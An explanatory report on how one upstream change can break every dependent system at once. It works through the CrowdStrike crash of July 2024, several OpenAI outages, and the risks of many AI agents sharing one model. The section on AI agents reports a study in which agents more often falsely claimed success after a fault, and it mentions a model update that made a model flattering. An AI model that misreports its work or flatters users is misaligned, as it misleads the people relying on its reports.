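# Single upstream changes that break every dependent system at once

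## How one upstream change reaches every dependent system

An upstream system supplies something that other systems, called its dependent systems, need in order to work, such as software, a trained AI model or computing capacity in a data centre. When many systems depend on the same upstream system, one change or fault in it can stop or alter all of them at about the same time, even if their owners do not know of one another.

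A web browser is an everyday example. When an engineer changes its code, the company that makes it builds a new version and puts it on its servers. Every installed copy of the browser checks those servers from time to time, downloads the new version and runs it after the next restart, without the user doing anything. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) used logs from Google's web servers to compare four browsers, ranging from Google's own Chrome, which updated itself without asking, to Opera, whose users had to reinstall the whole program. Frei (2009) reported in *New Browser Security Paper*, the study's announcement, that three weeks after a minor release, 97% of Chrome users on the same major version had it, compared with 85% for Firefox.

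A change to a hosted AI model takes an even shorter path to the systems that depend on it. The model runs on the provider's machines, and other companies' software calls it through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Customers have no copies to update, so once the provider replaces the model for everyone, every customer's next request goes to the new one.

A fault's blast radius is the share of dependent systems it reaches before someone stops it. For AI, that share could be large. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and AI researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that three model providers supply more than 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing those deployments run on. A fault at one provider may not reach all its customers, though, because each provider runs several families of models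 that fail in different ways.

### Common causes and cascades

Engineers had terms for this long before AI. The standard definition of a common-cause failure, given in Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), is the failure from a single cause of several items that people would otherwise treat as independent. In a cascade, by contrast, one part fails and brings down the next, and so on. Zhao, Cai and colleagues, in *Failure dependence and cascading failures*, find that every definition of a cascade they review includes an initial event, its propagation and an escalation of the outcome. Their examples include the Italian blackout of 2003, which affected about 56 million people.

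Electropedia's *common-cause outage occurrence* (2017) specifies that the individual outages in a common-cause outage "are not consequences of each other". This distinguishes them from outages that spread from one system to another. For example, lightning can knock out both circuits of a double power line without either circuit's failure causing the other's. A bad software update likewise breaks each system directly.

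Common cause failures and cascading failures need different defences. *Safety barriers against common cause failure and cascading failure* describes defending against the first by removing whatever couples the components to a shared cause, and against the second by blocking the paths along which a failure travels. A firewall between two companies may stop a cascade, but it does not stop an update that each company downloads directly from the supplier.

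Real incidents often combine common-cause and cascading failures. A model provider's outage affects all its customers at once, which is a common-cause failure. It becomes a cascading failure when some of those customers send their traffic to a rival and overload its servers, so that companies that never used the first provider lose service too.

### Four kinds of upstream event

Upstream events differ a good deal in what the dependents notice, and when.

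A change can crash the systems that receive it. Their owners see machines or programs stop, usually soon after the update arrives, and may first look for a local cause because nobody told them anything had changed. Repair can be slow because a machine that cannot start cannot download the fix. Windows computers around the world failed this way in the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024.

In a loss of service, the upstream system stops responding, and requests to it return errors or hang even though nothing in the dependent systems has changed. Each dependent system fails at its next request, so a busy customer-service chatbot fails within seconds, while a report scheduled for midnight doesn't fail until then. Most dependent systems recover when the upstream system does, apart from any backlog from the outage.

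A silent change produces no error. The model keeps answering at its normal speed, but its answers are different, so error monitoring shows nothing unusual. It can take days or weeks for a system's owner to learn of the change from users' complaints or from a drift in a business figure, such as the share of refund requests approved, and some owners may never learn of it. Each owner sees the odd behavior in only one product and can't easily find out that thousands of others have the same problem. The best-known case is the ChatGPT sycophancy update of April 2025, which made the model more flattering.

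The last kind of change is the withdrawal of a version, which dependents can know about in advance if the supplier gives notice and someone reads it. On the withdrawal date, either requests for the old version fail, causing an outage that will not end by itself, or the supplier forwards them to a newer model, making the withdrawal a silent change. Trout and colleagues count model retirement as a shared exposure for insurers, since the risks of many businesses shift together when a popular model is retired.

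### A thousand agents and one fault

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. If each agent fails on 1% of days, an average of ten agents fail per day, whether or not they fail together.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the faults are independent, the number of daily failures has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. On most days between 4 and 16 agents fail, and the company can plan for that. If every failure comes from one shared fault, then on average all 1,000 agents fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99.

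Reality usually lies in between. Reliability engineers use a number called the beta factor for the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, and Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, in *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, set it at 0.1 in a worked example. Even that modest share changes the picture for the 1,000 agents:

| Share of failures from the common fault | Average failures per day | Standard deviation | Days on which all 1,000 fail | Average of the squared number of failures |
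|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3.1 | practically never | 110 |
| One in ten | 10 | 31.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,090 |
| All | 10 | 99.5 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

Whether the bunching matters depends on how harm adds up. If each failed agent does the same amount of harm, bunching does not matter over the long run. But a firm with enough clerks to do the work of ten missing agents does not have enough to do the work of a thousand, so the thousandth failure does much more harm than the tenth. The last column roughly represents such cases by assuming that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, which makes the fully shared fault about 90 times as bad. If the main expense is instead a fixed one, such as calling out a repair team, the company would prefer one terrible day in a hundred to a small problem every day.

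Bunching also defeats backups. Suppose two agents are each down one day in 100, and one is the other's backup. If their faults are independent, both are down on one day in 10,000. If they share every fault, both are down on one day in 100, as if there were no backup. Nuclear plants, which duplicate their safety equipment to provide backups, have had this problem for decades. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concluded from operating experience and risk studies that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems.

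A shared fault is also hard to detect in advance. If every failure affects all 1,000 agents at once, 100 days without a failure provide only 100 independent observations, even though they add up to 100,000 agent-days. A fault that occurs on 1% of days has a 37% chance of not appearing in that time.

### Why central updating is popular anyway

The channel that can deliver a fault to everyone can also deliver the repair. Chrome's 97% meant that a security hole was closed for nearly all its users within three weeks, and such speed is becoming more valuable. In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI helps people find software flaws faster, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The centre advised them to "update by default" and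 turn on automatic updates, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. Trout and colleagues call rapid patching an underappreciated benefit of AI's pace, because hidden weaknesses have less time to accumulate when suppliers rebuild much of the technology every few months.

The other attraction of a shared supplier is expertise. It can employ specialists that a thousand small customers couldn't each afford, and when those specialists find a bug, they fix it once. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a related point about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If all employers rank applicants with the same algorithm, discrimination may be easier to detect and remove because the outcomes trace back to a single ranking. They conclude that relying on one algorithm is less problematic than its critics suppose. This conclusion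 applies only partly to upstream faults, because their main model fixes the number of jobs, so a bad algorithm changes who gets hired but not how many people do. An outage has no such limit on total losses and can harm every dependent system at once.

The opposing argument is that failures and errors become correlated when many parties rely on the same system. Geer, Jardine and Leverett argue in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* that systemic risk grows as the internet concentrates around a few hubs, and they recommend more diversity of systems, software and firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms can end up worse off overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative each of them has. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) attributes this result to correlated errors among the adopters.

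Suppose a central supplier's experts cut the failure rate of the 1,000 agents tenfold, from 1% of days to 0.1%, but every remaining failure hits all the agents at once. Average failures drop from ten a day to one, so harm also falls tenfold if it is proportional to the number of failures. If harm grows with the square of that number, average daily harm rises from 110 to 1,000, which leaves the company about nine times worse off. To break even, the supplier could fail only once in roughly 9,100 days, or 25 years. The square is only an illustration, and few people know the real curve for their own business. But a customer who compares suppliers on average reliability alone overlooks the risk of simultaneous failures, which central updating increases.

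### When the dependents are AI agents

Ordinary software that loses an upstream service mostly stops. An agent may stop partway through a task, such as after sending a payment but before recording the order, and whoever resumes the task has to work out what has already happened. Agents are not good at this. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks with an injected fault, and the agents mishandled the fault in about half of the runs. Among the tasks that they failed because of the fault and where the test detected mishandling, 69% involved a duplicated action. False claims of success rose from 27% of runs without the fault to 40% with it. In these tests, single agents met faults one at a time, but an upstream outage would interrupt every agent on the same model at the same time.

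Retries can prolong an outage. If each agent normally sends one request a minute but retries every second while a service is down, the service will face sixty times its usual load when it comes back and may fail again. Any software can cause this, but agents make it worse if they also look for other ways to finish their tasks and send extra requests to other services.

A silent change raises a different problem, because agents act on their judgment and an update can shift the judgment of all of them in the same direction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) compares this with the US stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when stocks lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms did not start the crash but contributed to it. Hammond and colleagues point out that traders with similar strategies can all sell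 at once when they react to a common signal, and that the danger could grow if a few models make the decisions behind a vast number of seemingly different agents.

Small errors can also compound as agents pass work to one another. When the same team had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. No update was involved, but one that made the model slightly less accurate would add errors at every step of such a chain, so a common cause can set off a cascade here too.

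Companies also use agents to check other agents, but the checkers can be useless as a backup if they run on the same model as the agent they check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when one model writes, defends and tests a piece of software, its mistakes in the three roles tend to coincide. An upstream change to a shared model would alter the worker and its checkers on the same day.

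It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats it as established that agents sharing a model may fail together, and cites a study in which joint errors were 3.5 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. But that study used older kinds of machine learning and did not vary whether the agents shared a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited. The shortage of recorded cases offers little reassurance, because the mechanism is plausible and shared faults can stay hidden for a long time.

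The usual fix for a bad update is rollback, which means returning to the previous version. But rolling back an agent's model does not reverse what the agent has already done, such as making duplicate payments or selling shares. Hammond and colleagues therefore suggest building ways to undo agents' actions. They add that the most important systems might even need rules on when models are updated, so that the agents do not all change at once.

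## The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024

A rollback can also come too late for ordinary software. On Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, sent a faulty data file to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but the crashed machines already had a copy on their disks. Many crashed again each time they started, and people had to repair them one by one. Airlines halted flights, hospitals and government agencies lost access to computer systems, and the disruption continued into the following week.

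### Why the sensor runs in the kernel

Falcon, CrowdStrike's main product, protects companies' computers from attackers. Each computer runs a program called the sensor, which records events such as a program starting or a file changing. The sensor looks for combinations of events that suggest an attack and can block what it finds.

Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory and hardware that other programs use. Most programs run outside the kernel, in user mode, where Windows can close a faulty program and leave the rest of the machine running. Kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), so a serious error there stops the whole computer.

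Security companies accept this risk because a kernel driver, a program that runs inside the kernel, can see every process start and every file change, and can block either before it takes effect. It can also be faster at analysing heavy network traffic, and an attacker with administrator rights will find it much harder to shut down than an ordinary program. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* adds that some ransomware encrypts files through paging, the mechanism by which Windows moves memory to and from the disk. User-mode software can hardly intercept this, because Windows might have just moved that software's own memory to the disk.

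The sensor also loads early when the computer starts. Some malware starts before ordinary programs do, and it might alter the system so that a sensor loaded afterward gets false information. Windows lets approved security companies load a driver at this early stage, and CrowdStrike does so.

Running in the kernel, as CrowdStrike's sensor did, was common for security products. msuiche's *Bob and Alice in Kernel Land Part 2* counted at least 1,152 kernel drivers for this kind of protection, from 637 vendors. Even when a product needs kernel access, Microsoft recommends keeping only a small part there, to collect data and block attacks, and moving the rest to user mode, including the part that reads new content. CrowdStrike's sensor read its new content in the kernel.

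CrowdStrike replies that bugs in some user-mode services can crash a machine too. It still had customers on versions as old as Windows 7, which lack the newer user-mode facilities, and it shipped one kernel-level sensor for all of them. Supporting those old versions was a real constraint. But the argument about user-mode crashes has little bearing on the fault of 19 July, because the same fault in an ordinary user-mode program would have ended that program and left Windows running.

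### Two routes for updates

CrowdStrike updated its sensors in two ways, with very different safeguards. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), engineers ran automated and manual tests on new versions of the sensor itself, installed them on the company's own computers, then released them to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could run the latest version or stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also put each release through Microsoft's certification tests for Windows drivers.

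The other route carried Rapid Response Content, data that specifies which new behaviour the installed sensors should look for. CrowdStrike packed this data into "channel files", ran an automatic check called the Content Validator, and sent the files out without first trying them on a small group of customers. Customers could not postpone the files, so a hospital that kept its sensors two versions behind would still have received them at the same time as everyone else.

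CrowdStrike used the fast route because attackers keep changing their methods, and a new sensor version takes much longer to test and release than a file of patterns. But it sent the file of 19 July to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done customers little harm.

CrowdStrike correctly stressed that Rapid Response Content is "not code or a kernel driver". The processor never executes the file's contents, but a data file can still make existing code follow a path it has never taken before. A company that tests its code much more thoroughly than its data may never test those paths.

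### How the file crashed Windows

CrowdStrike (2024) describes a "template type" as a pre-made form that helps its experts respond quickly to threats. The blank form is part of the sensor's code. To look for a new kind of attack, an engineer fills in the fields and sends the completed form in a channel file, without changing the code.

On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which included a new form for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, the channels Windows programs use to pass data to one another. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the form's definition listed 21 fields. Engineers could enter a pattern in each field for the sensor to compare with one piece of information about activity on the pipe, but the code that gathered this information supplied only 20 pieces.

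The missing 21st piece of information caused no problems for almost five months, because every completed form had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look that piece up.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a new version of Channel File 291, the file for named pipes, with two more completed forms. One had a specific pattern in the 21st field. Sensors loaded the file without trouble, but the next time Windows reported activity on a pipe, the sensor tried to compare that pattern with the 21st piece of information.

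The 20 pieces were in memory as a list of 20 addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. To get the 21st, the sensor read one place past the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read, and treated whatever number was there as an address. The code checked for zero, which programs usually use to mark a missing address. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, the number was not zero but did not point to valid memory, so Windows stopped the machine when the sensor tried to read from it. The sensor had error handling for bad content, but that kind of handling cannot catch this fault in the kernel.

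Microsoft examined crash reports from its customers and confirmed the out-of-bounds read in CrowdStrike's driver. It also found that the driver had opened Channel File 291, but did not trace how the file led to the bad read. The explanation involving the 21 fields therefore comes from CrowdStrike alone. It is credible because the company published the contents of the list from a crashed machine, which had 20 valid addresses followed by a bad one.

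### Why every check passed it

CrowdStrike had several chances to find the mismatch before 19 July, and one more on the day.

| Check | What it examined | Why the fault got through |
|---|---|---|
| Build of the sensor | The sensor's code and the form's definition | The build tool did not compare the 21 fields in the definition with the 20 pieces of information in the code |
| Development tests | The flow of data and the resulting alerts, partly through 12 automated test cases | Every completed form had a wildcard in the 21st field |
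| Windows certification | The sensor, with the channel files of that date | The July file did not exist yet |
| Stress test, 5 March | The load on the computer and the number of detections | The test form matched any value in any field |
| Four earlier forms, March and April | Behaviour on customers' computers | All four had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Content Validator, 19 July | The new file against the form's definition | The file used 21 fields and the definition listed 21 |

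Of these checks, only the Content Validator examined the new file. It compared the file with the definition, and the two matched. It did not check the number that mattered, the 20 in the sensor's code. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator.

The six checks gave less protection than their number suggests, because the tests and the early releases all left a wildcard in the 21st field. Any fault that this hid from the first of them was certain to get past the others as well. CrowdStrike says it released the July file because of the March stress test, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases. Those releases were good evidence about the other 20 fields but provided none about the 21st.

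The easiest missing check was to load the new file into a working sensor on a test computer. CrowdStrike had done this for the first form in March but did not require it for later ones. Windows programs use named pipes constantly, so a single test machine would almost certainly have crashed within minutes. The company now tests every new form this way and sends channel files out in stages.

CrowdStrike's sensor also did not check that a list was long enough before reading an item from it. This check would not have made the new form work, but the comparison would have failed without crashing computers worldwide. The company added the check to its code on 25 July, six days after the crash. Its engineers had written the missing check for the build tool on the day of the crash. None of these repairs was difficult, so it is hard to argue that the fault was too obscure to catch.

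### Repair by hand

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that were off or offline for those 78 minutes were safe, because they received the good version when they next connected. Macs and Linux machines were also unaffected, as were sensors older than version 7.11, which did not have the new form.

Withdrawing the file did much less for the computers that had already crashed, because the faulty file was still on their disks. The sensor loads early in every restart to prevent attackers from getting in first, so it read the faulty file before the computer could download the good one, and crashed Windows again at the next event on a pipe. Some machines recovered after several restarts because they downloaded the good file before crashing. On the others, someone had to start Windows in a reduced mode without the sensor, delete the file and restart.

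This work is easy on one laptop at a technician's desk, but harder on a screen above an airport gate or on the laptop of a remote employee who has never seen the recovery menu. Many companies also encrypt their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature that can require a long recovery key before anyone can change files this way. Companies that kept their keys on a server had a further problem if that server had also crashed. TechTarget reported on a workaround for BitLocker a few days after the crash.

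At ten minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 1.4 million hours, or some 700 years of full-time work for one person. No central team could do that quickly, however good its fix. Microsoft (2024) had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock and published a recovery tool, but customers' own staff had to do much of the work. How quickly each company recovered depended mainly on how many people it could send to its machines.

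Many systems were back within hours, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), and by the evening of 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the remaining gap may have been ordinary variation. But the 99% covers all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If a quarter of them had crashed, for example, a 1% overall shortfall could mean that 4% of the crashed machines were still down after ten days. A sensor could also be online before the business using it was working normally again.

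### Counting the damage

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but does not explain how the estimate was made.

Microsoft also has a partial count, from the reports Windows computers can send it after a crash. In these reports, crashes of CrowdStrike's driver rose from none the day before the outage to more than 4 million on the day itself, on more than 2 million machines, according to *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage*. The true numbers must be higher, because Microsoft collects only a sample of reports, and only from customers who agree to share them. The count is consistent with the estimate if about one in four affected machines sent a report.

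Airlines were the most visible victims, among them Delta, which later sued CrowdStrike. Airlines know exactly how many flights they cancelled, whereas most of the other damage was not measured this precisely. It is less clear how many of the cancellations to blame on the crash, because a cancelled flight leaves its aircraft and crew in the wrong city, which can lead to more cancellations days later, when the computers are working again. The number of these later cancellations depends partly on how well the airline reorganises itself.

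The dollar estimates come from models. Digital Health Insights gives a range of $5 billion to $10 billion for the Fortune 500 and close to $2 billion for healthcare. Such models typically start from assumptions about which companies use the product, how long their systems were down and how much money they lose per hour of downtime. Nobody has added up the companies' actual losses, and the Fortune 500 range leaves out smaller companies and the rest of the world. The estimates are good enough to conclude that the losses ran to billions of dollars, but not to be much more precise.

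The most careful attempt to measure the harm in one industry is a study of US hospitals in *JAMA Network Open* by researchers at the University of California San Diego. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that the researchers chose hospitals that used Epic's medical-records software and had at least one public internet address for exchanging patient data. They sent signals to the hospitals' internet-connected systems at regular intervals and recorded which ones stopped responding on 19 July.

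Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34%) had at least one disruption. The researchers found 1,098 services that had stopped responding. They classed 239 of these as patient-facing, such as medical imaging and the portals where patients book appointments. Another 169 supported hospital operations, including email and staff schedules, and 58 supported research. They could not classify the remaining 632, or judged them irrelevant to the hospital's current work. Many services came back within six hours, but 43 were down for more than 48 hours.

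CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", objecting that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows, had CrowdStrike installed, or had really been down. The objection is partly right, because the researchers recorded only that systems did not respond and inferred the cause from the date. They acknowledge that a system may fail to respond for other reasons. With thousands of addresses being watched, some hospitals will have an unresponsive system even on an ordinary Friday, and the more that do, the less of the 34% can be attributed to CrowdStrike.

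The method can also miss damage because it detects only systems that answer signals sent over the internet. It would not detect a crashed computer at a nurse's station, for example, and the researchers say that services behind firewalls or in the cloud are harder to measure. It is therefore unclear whether 759 is too high or too low. The method also counts services rather than patients, so it can't show whether anyone was harmed.

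### How so few computers did so much harm

The crash caused severe disruption even though it affected less than 1% of Windows machines, as *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports. Microsoft's explanation is that many of the organisations that use CrowdStrike run critical services. CrowdStrike's Falcon is a product for organisations, so a home computer was very unlikely to have it.

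The crashes were also concentrated in certain companies. A company that buys a security product usually installs it on nearly all its computers, since an attacker needs only one unprotected computer. Most companies therefore lost no computers on 19 July, while some lost a large part of theirs at once. If a fault had hit 1% of the world's Windows computers at random, a company with 1,000 of them would have lost about ten, and its staff could have shared the rest for a day. The failures were bunched together, as with the 1,000 agents, but by company as well as by day. Backups failed in the same way, because a spare computer with the same sensor was likely to have crashed too.

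The timing probably made the disruption worse. At 04:09 UTC it was just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney. Across the Americas and Europe, many office laptops were switched off and so were not affected. The computers still running there included those that organisations need overnight, such as hospital systems and airport displays.

Much of the harm fell on people with no connection to CrowdStrike, such as travellers whose flights were cancelled. The crash was a common-cause failure, but it set off cascading failures among organisations that relied on the affected computers. A count of crashed machines leaves out these later failures.

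### Moving security products out of the kernel

In September 2024 Microsoft met security companies to discuss how Windows could give them what they need without their own kernel drivers. By June 2025 it was about to let them privately test the first version of the Windows endpoint security platform, according to OSNews' *Microsoft is moving antivirus providers out of the Windows kernel*. Microsoft released the platform for general use on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

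According to Microsoft's *What's next*, a security product on the platform runs in user mode and tells Windows which events to report, such as new processes or changes to files. Windows notifies the product when those events happen and can block them on the product's behalf. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to have products on the platform by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to follow with Falcon in the first quarter of 2027.

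If CrowdStrike's sensor had read Channel File 291 in user mode, the invalid memory read would probably have ended only one process. Windows would have kept running, and the computer could have downloaded the corrected file without manual repair. Customers would have had weaker protection for an hour or two, which matters for a security product but would have been much less harmful than the crashes.

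The platform, which is available only on Windows 11, will take time to bring this benefit and may never bring all of it. CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, Alex Ionescu, describes it as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has, which suggests that the company will keep its own driver. If so, whether a future fault could crash Windows will depend on which part of the sensor reads the new content.

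David Weston, the Microsoft vice president who led the company's response to the crash, doubts that the kernel was the main issue. He told SecurityWeek that safe deployment practices, such as releasing updates in stages, are the best tool for stopping outages, and that the choice between kernel and user mode is "a much smaller part of the problem". The events of 19 July mostly support his view, because a test on a few machines would have stopped the file before it reached the rest. But careful release only limits how many computers receive a fault. Running the software in user mode also limits what the fault does to each computer, and the recovery was so slow because of the state each computer was in.

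The platform also moves some of the risk to Microsoft. DbgMan (2026), in *WESP*, reverse-engineered the software and found that part of it still runs in the kernel, as a single Microsoft driver that runs the rules of all the security products. One well-tested driver is probably safer than hundreds from different vendors, and Microsoft wrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many errors of the kind that crashed CrowdStrike's sensor. Windows can also restore itself if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble at start-up. But CrowdStrike's mistake in 2024 crashed only computers that ran its own product, while a serious bug in the shared driver could reach the customers of every company that adopts the platform.

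## Internal changes that stopped a model provider's whole service

CrowdStrike's file crashed its customers' computers, and the customers had to repair them. When a company that hosts an AI model makes a bad change, its own machines fail, so customers have nothing to repair but can't speed up the fix.

### How a request reaches a model

A question typed into ChatGPT goes through several steps before it reaches a model. The provider's web servers first check who sent it, using a login for a person or a secret key for a developer's program. A rate limiter then checks that the customer has not sent more requests than their plan allows. Next, a router picks machines that run the right model and have room for more work. Finally, a GPU server, a machine with the specialised chips that large models need, produces an answer. Providers arrange these steps differently, and many requests also need a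 database, for example to load earlier conversations.

OpenAI assigns its GPU capacity to particular models, so a fault in part of that capacity can affect some models much more than others. On 4 March 2026, a scheduling system carried out a backlog of changes all at once and took several model-serving systems out of service together. OpenAI reported about 30 minutes of errors and delays, with GPT-4o mini the worst affected of its major models.

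A fault in the login system usually reaches more products. On 20 April 2026 the system that authorises ChatGPT requests was overloaded for more than an hour, and some people also could not log in to OpenAI's developer platform or to Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI, a temporary disruption elsewhere started the overload, and automatic retries helped keep it going.

A login fault stops only requests that need a login at that moment. When a login database failed twice on 21 July 2026, people who had already signed in could keep using ChatGPT, and OpenAI said the models were not directly affected.

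All these steps rely on the software that manages the machines. OpenAI uses Kubernetes, which groups machines, called nodes, into clusters and decides which programs run on which node. The control plane manages the cluster, and the data plane runs the programs that answer users. In principle, the control plane can fail for a while without users noticing, because programs already running keep running.

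### The monitoring tool of 11 December 2024

OpenAI installed a new monitoring tool on all its clusters to get a better view of its control planes. The change took down ChatGPT, the API and the video generator Sora, and it took four hours and 22 minutes for all three to recover fully. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes the failure in unusual detail.

The tool made every node send requests to the control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, explains that this can happen when a monitoring tool needs only a list of the programs on its own node, but the control plane has to read the list for the whole cluster and then filter it. Mauskop works at Render, a cloud hosting company that had a similar failure earlier that year.

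If the number of requests and the work each one takes both grow with the size of the cluster, the total load grows with the square of that size. A test cluster a tenth as large as the real one would then have a hundredth of the load. OpenAI had tried the tool on a test cluster the day before and found no problems. Its engineers had also checked how much memory and processor time the tool would use, but not how much work it would create for the control plane.

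The control planes of most large clusters soon failed. This should not have stopped ChatGPT, but OpenAI's DNS depended on the control plane. DNS is the directory that turns names into network addresses, and the programs in a cluster use it to find one another. At first nothing seemed wrong, because each node kept a copy of the addresses it had looked up recently. As these copies expired over about 20 minutes, programs could no longer find each other.

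That delay let the rollout continue. OpenAI began applying the change at 2:51 pm Pacific time and finished at 3:20. The first alerts came at 3:13, 22 minutes into the 29-minute rollout. Customers began to notice at 3:16, and engineers identified the cause that same minute, while the tool was still reaching new clusters.

The engineers knew the cause but could not immediately fix it, because they had to remove the tool through the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They simultaneously tried to shrink the clusters to reduce the load, block new requests to the control plane, and add servers to handle the requests already waiting. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after they had found the cause. Some other clusters took longer because many programs restarted together and all tried to download what they needed.

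Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* compares the OpenAI outage with Facebook's 2021 outage, in which a network failure also disabled many of the tools engineers would normally have used to investigate it. It also notes that the new tool was part of an effort to make OpenAI's service more reliable.

Mauskop disputes one detail of OpenAI's account, because a DNS server in Kubernetes needs the control plane only when it starts and can then keep answering from memory. Render learned this in January 2022, when its engineers restarted the machines that ran both its DNS servers and its control plane. Mauskop suspects that OpenAI's DNS servers also shared machines with the control plane and had to restart during the overload.

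The hidden link between DNS and the control plane may have done more than the faulty tool to make OpenAI's outage serious. This is a guess about OpenAI's set-up, but Render's history makes it plausible. Render moved its DNS servers to other machines after 2022, and when a monitoring tool overwhelmed several of its control planes at once in May 2024, the programs already running carried on.

### The operating-system update of June 2025

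OpenAI's engineers had chosen to install the monitoring tool, but the outage of June 2025 began with an automatic update. At 11:36 pm on 9 June, a daily operating system update on the company's GPU servers restarted a program that manages network connections. This program conflicted with another networking program on the same machines. As a result, the servers lost all their routes, the entries that specify where a machine should send data, and became unreachable even though they were still working.

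Alerts went off at once, but only about 5% of requests failed in the first two hours, as OpenAI spread the work over its remaining servers. Between 2 am and 8 am, errors peaked at about 35% in ChatGPT and 25% in the API. OpenAI does not explain the jump, but 2 am in California is 10 am in London, so rising demand in Europe probably used up the spare capacity.

An error rate of 25% is worse for an agent than for a person asking one question. Suppose an agent needs 20 model calls to finish a task, and each call has an independent 25% chance of failing. Without retries, the agent finishes about one task in 300. If it tries each call up to four times, it finishes about 92% of its tasks, but it sends a third more requests to a service already short of servers.

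The repair was slow for much the same reason as in the CrowdStrike crash. A machine without a network connection cannot download a fix. OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers, so it began reinstalling their software from a standard copy. Unlike most of CrowdStrike's customers, it could automate much of the work. Most of the service was back by 8 am, but full recovery took until 3 pm, more than 15 hours after the update.

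OpenAI has since turned off daily automatic updates on these machines and now schedules them. This makes a repeat less likely but may leave security holes open for longer.

### The configuration change of June 2026

On the evening of 2 June 2026, OpenAI rolled out a new configuration that made one internal service repeatedly open connections to a shared system. The connections used up capacity that other services needed, which disrupted three products. ChatGPT users had trouble logging in and holding conversations. Developers who used the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for building on its models, waited longer than usual for an answer to begin. Codex rejected requests with HTTP 429, the standard code for "too many requests".

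The Codex rate-limit error was false. According to OpenAI, the system behind its rate limiter had become unhealthy, and Codex treated requests as if they had exceeded their limits. A developer who sees this error is likely to suspect their own program, and may slow it down or pay for a higher limit. Software often handles the error by waiting and retrying, so it may not record an outage.

Any rate limiter needs a rule for when it cannot check a customer's usage. Refusing the request protects the servers from a flood, but it turns a fault in a system that only counts requests into an outage. Letting the request through avoids that outage but leaves the servers exposed to a flood. OpenAI introduced a temporary measure to stop the false rejections. Codex recovered by about 10:35 pm, nearly an hour and a half before the other products.

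### Why these changes did so much damage

In all three outages, a change to one component disabled products that seemed to have little to do with it. Few people would expect a monitoring tool to stop a video generator, or too many connections to make Codex show customers a message that they had overused it. Engineers mostly test for the failures they can imagine, as OpenAI did when it measured how much memory the monitoring tool used.

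Two of the outages were harder to handle because their effects were delayed. In December 2024, stored addresses hid the fault for about 20 minutes, and in June 2025, spare servers absorbed most of the impact for over two hours. Such buffers help users, who might never notice a short fault, but they can make a harmful change look safe during a rollout. If a buffer hides a fault for 20 minutes, an engineer who waits ten minutes between steps will move to the next step before the fault appears.

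Repairs took longest when the fault also cut engineers off from the machines. In June 2026, engineers could still disable the bad configuration and redirect traffic, and the service was back to normal in about two and a quarter hours. The two earlier outages lasted more than four hours and more than 15 hours. Three cases are weak evidence about repair times, particularly since OpenAI chose which details to publish, but it makes sense that a repair is slow when it depends on the broken system.

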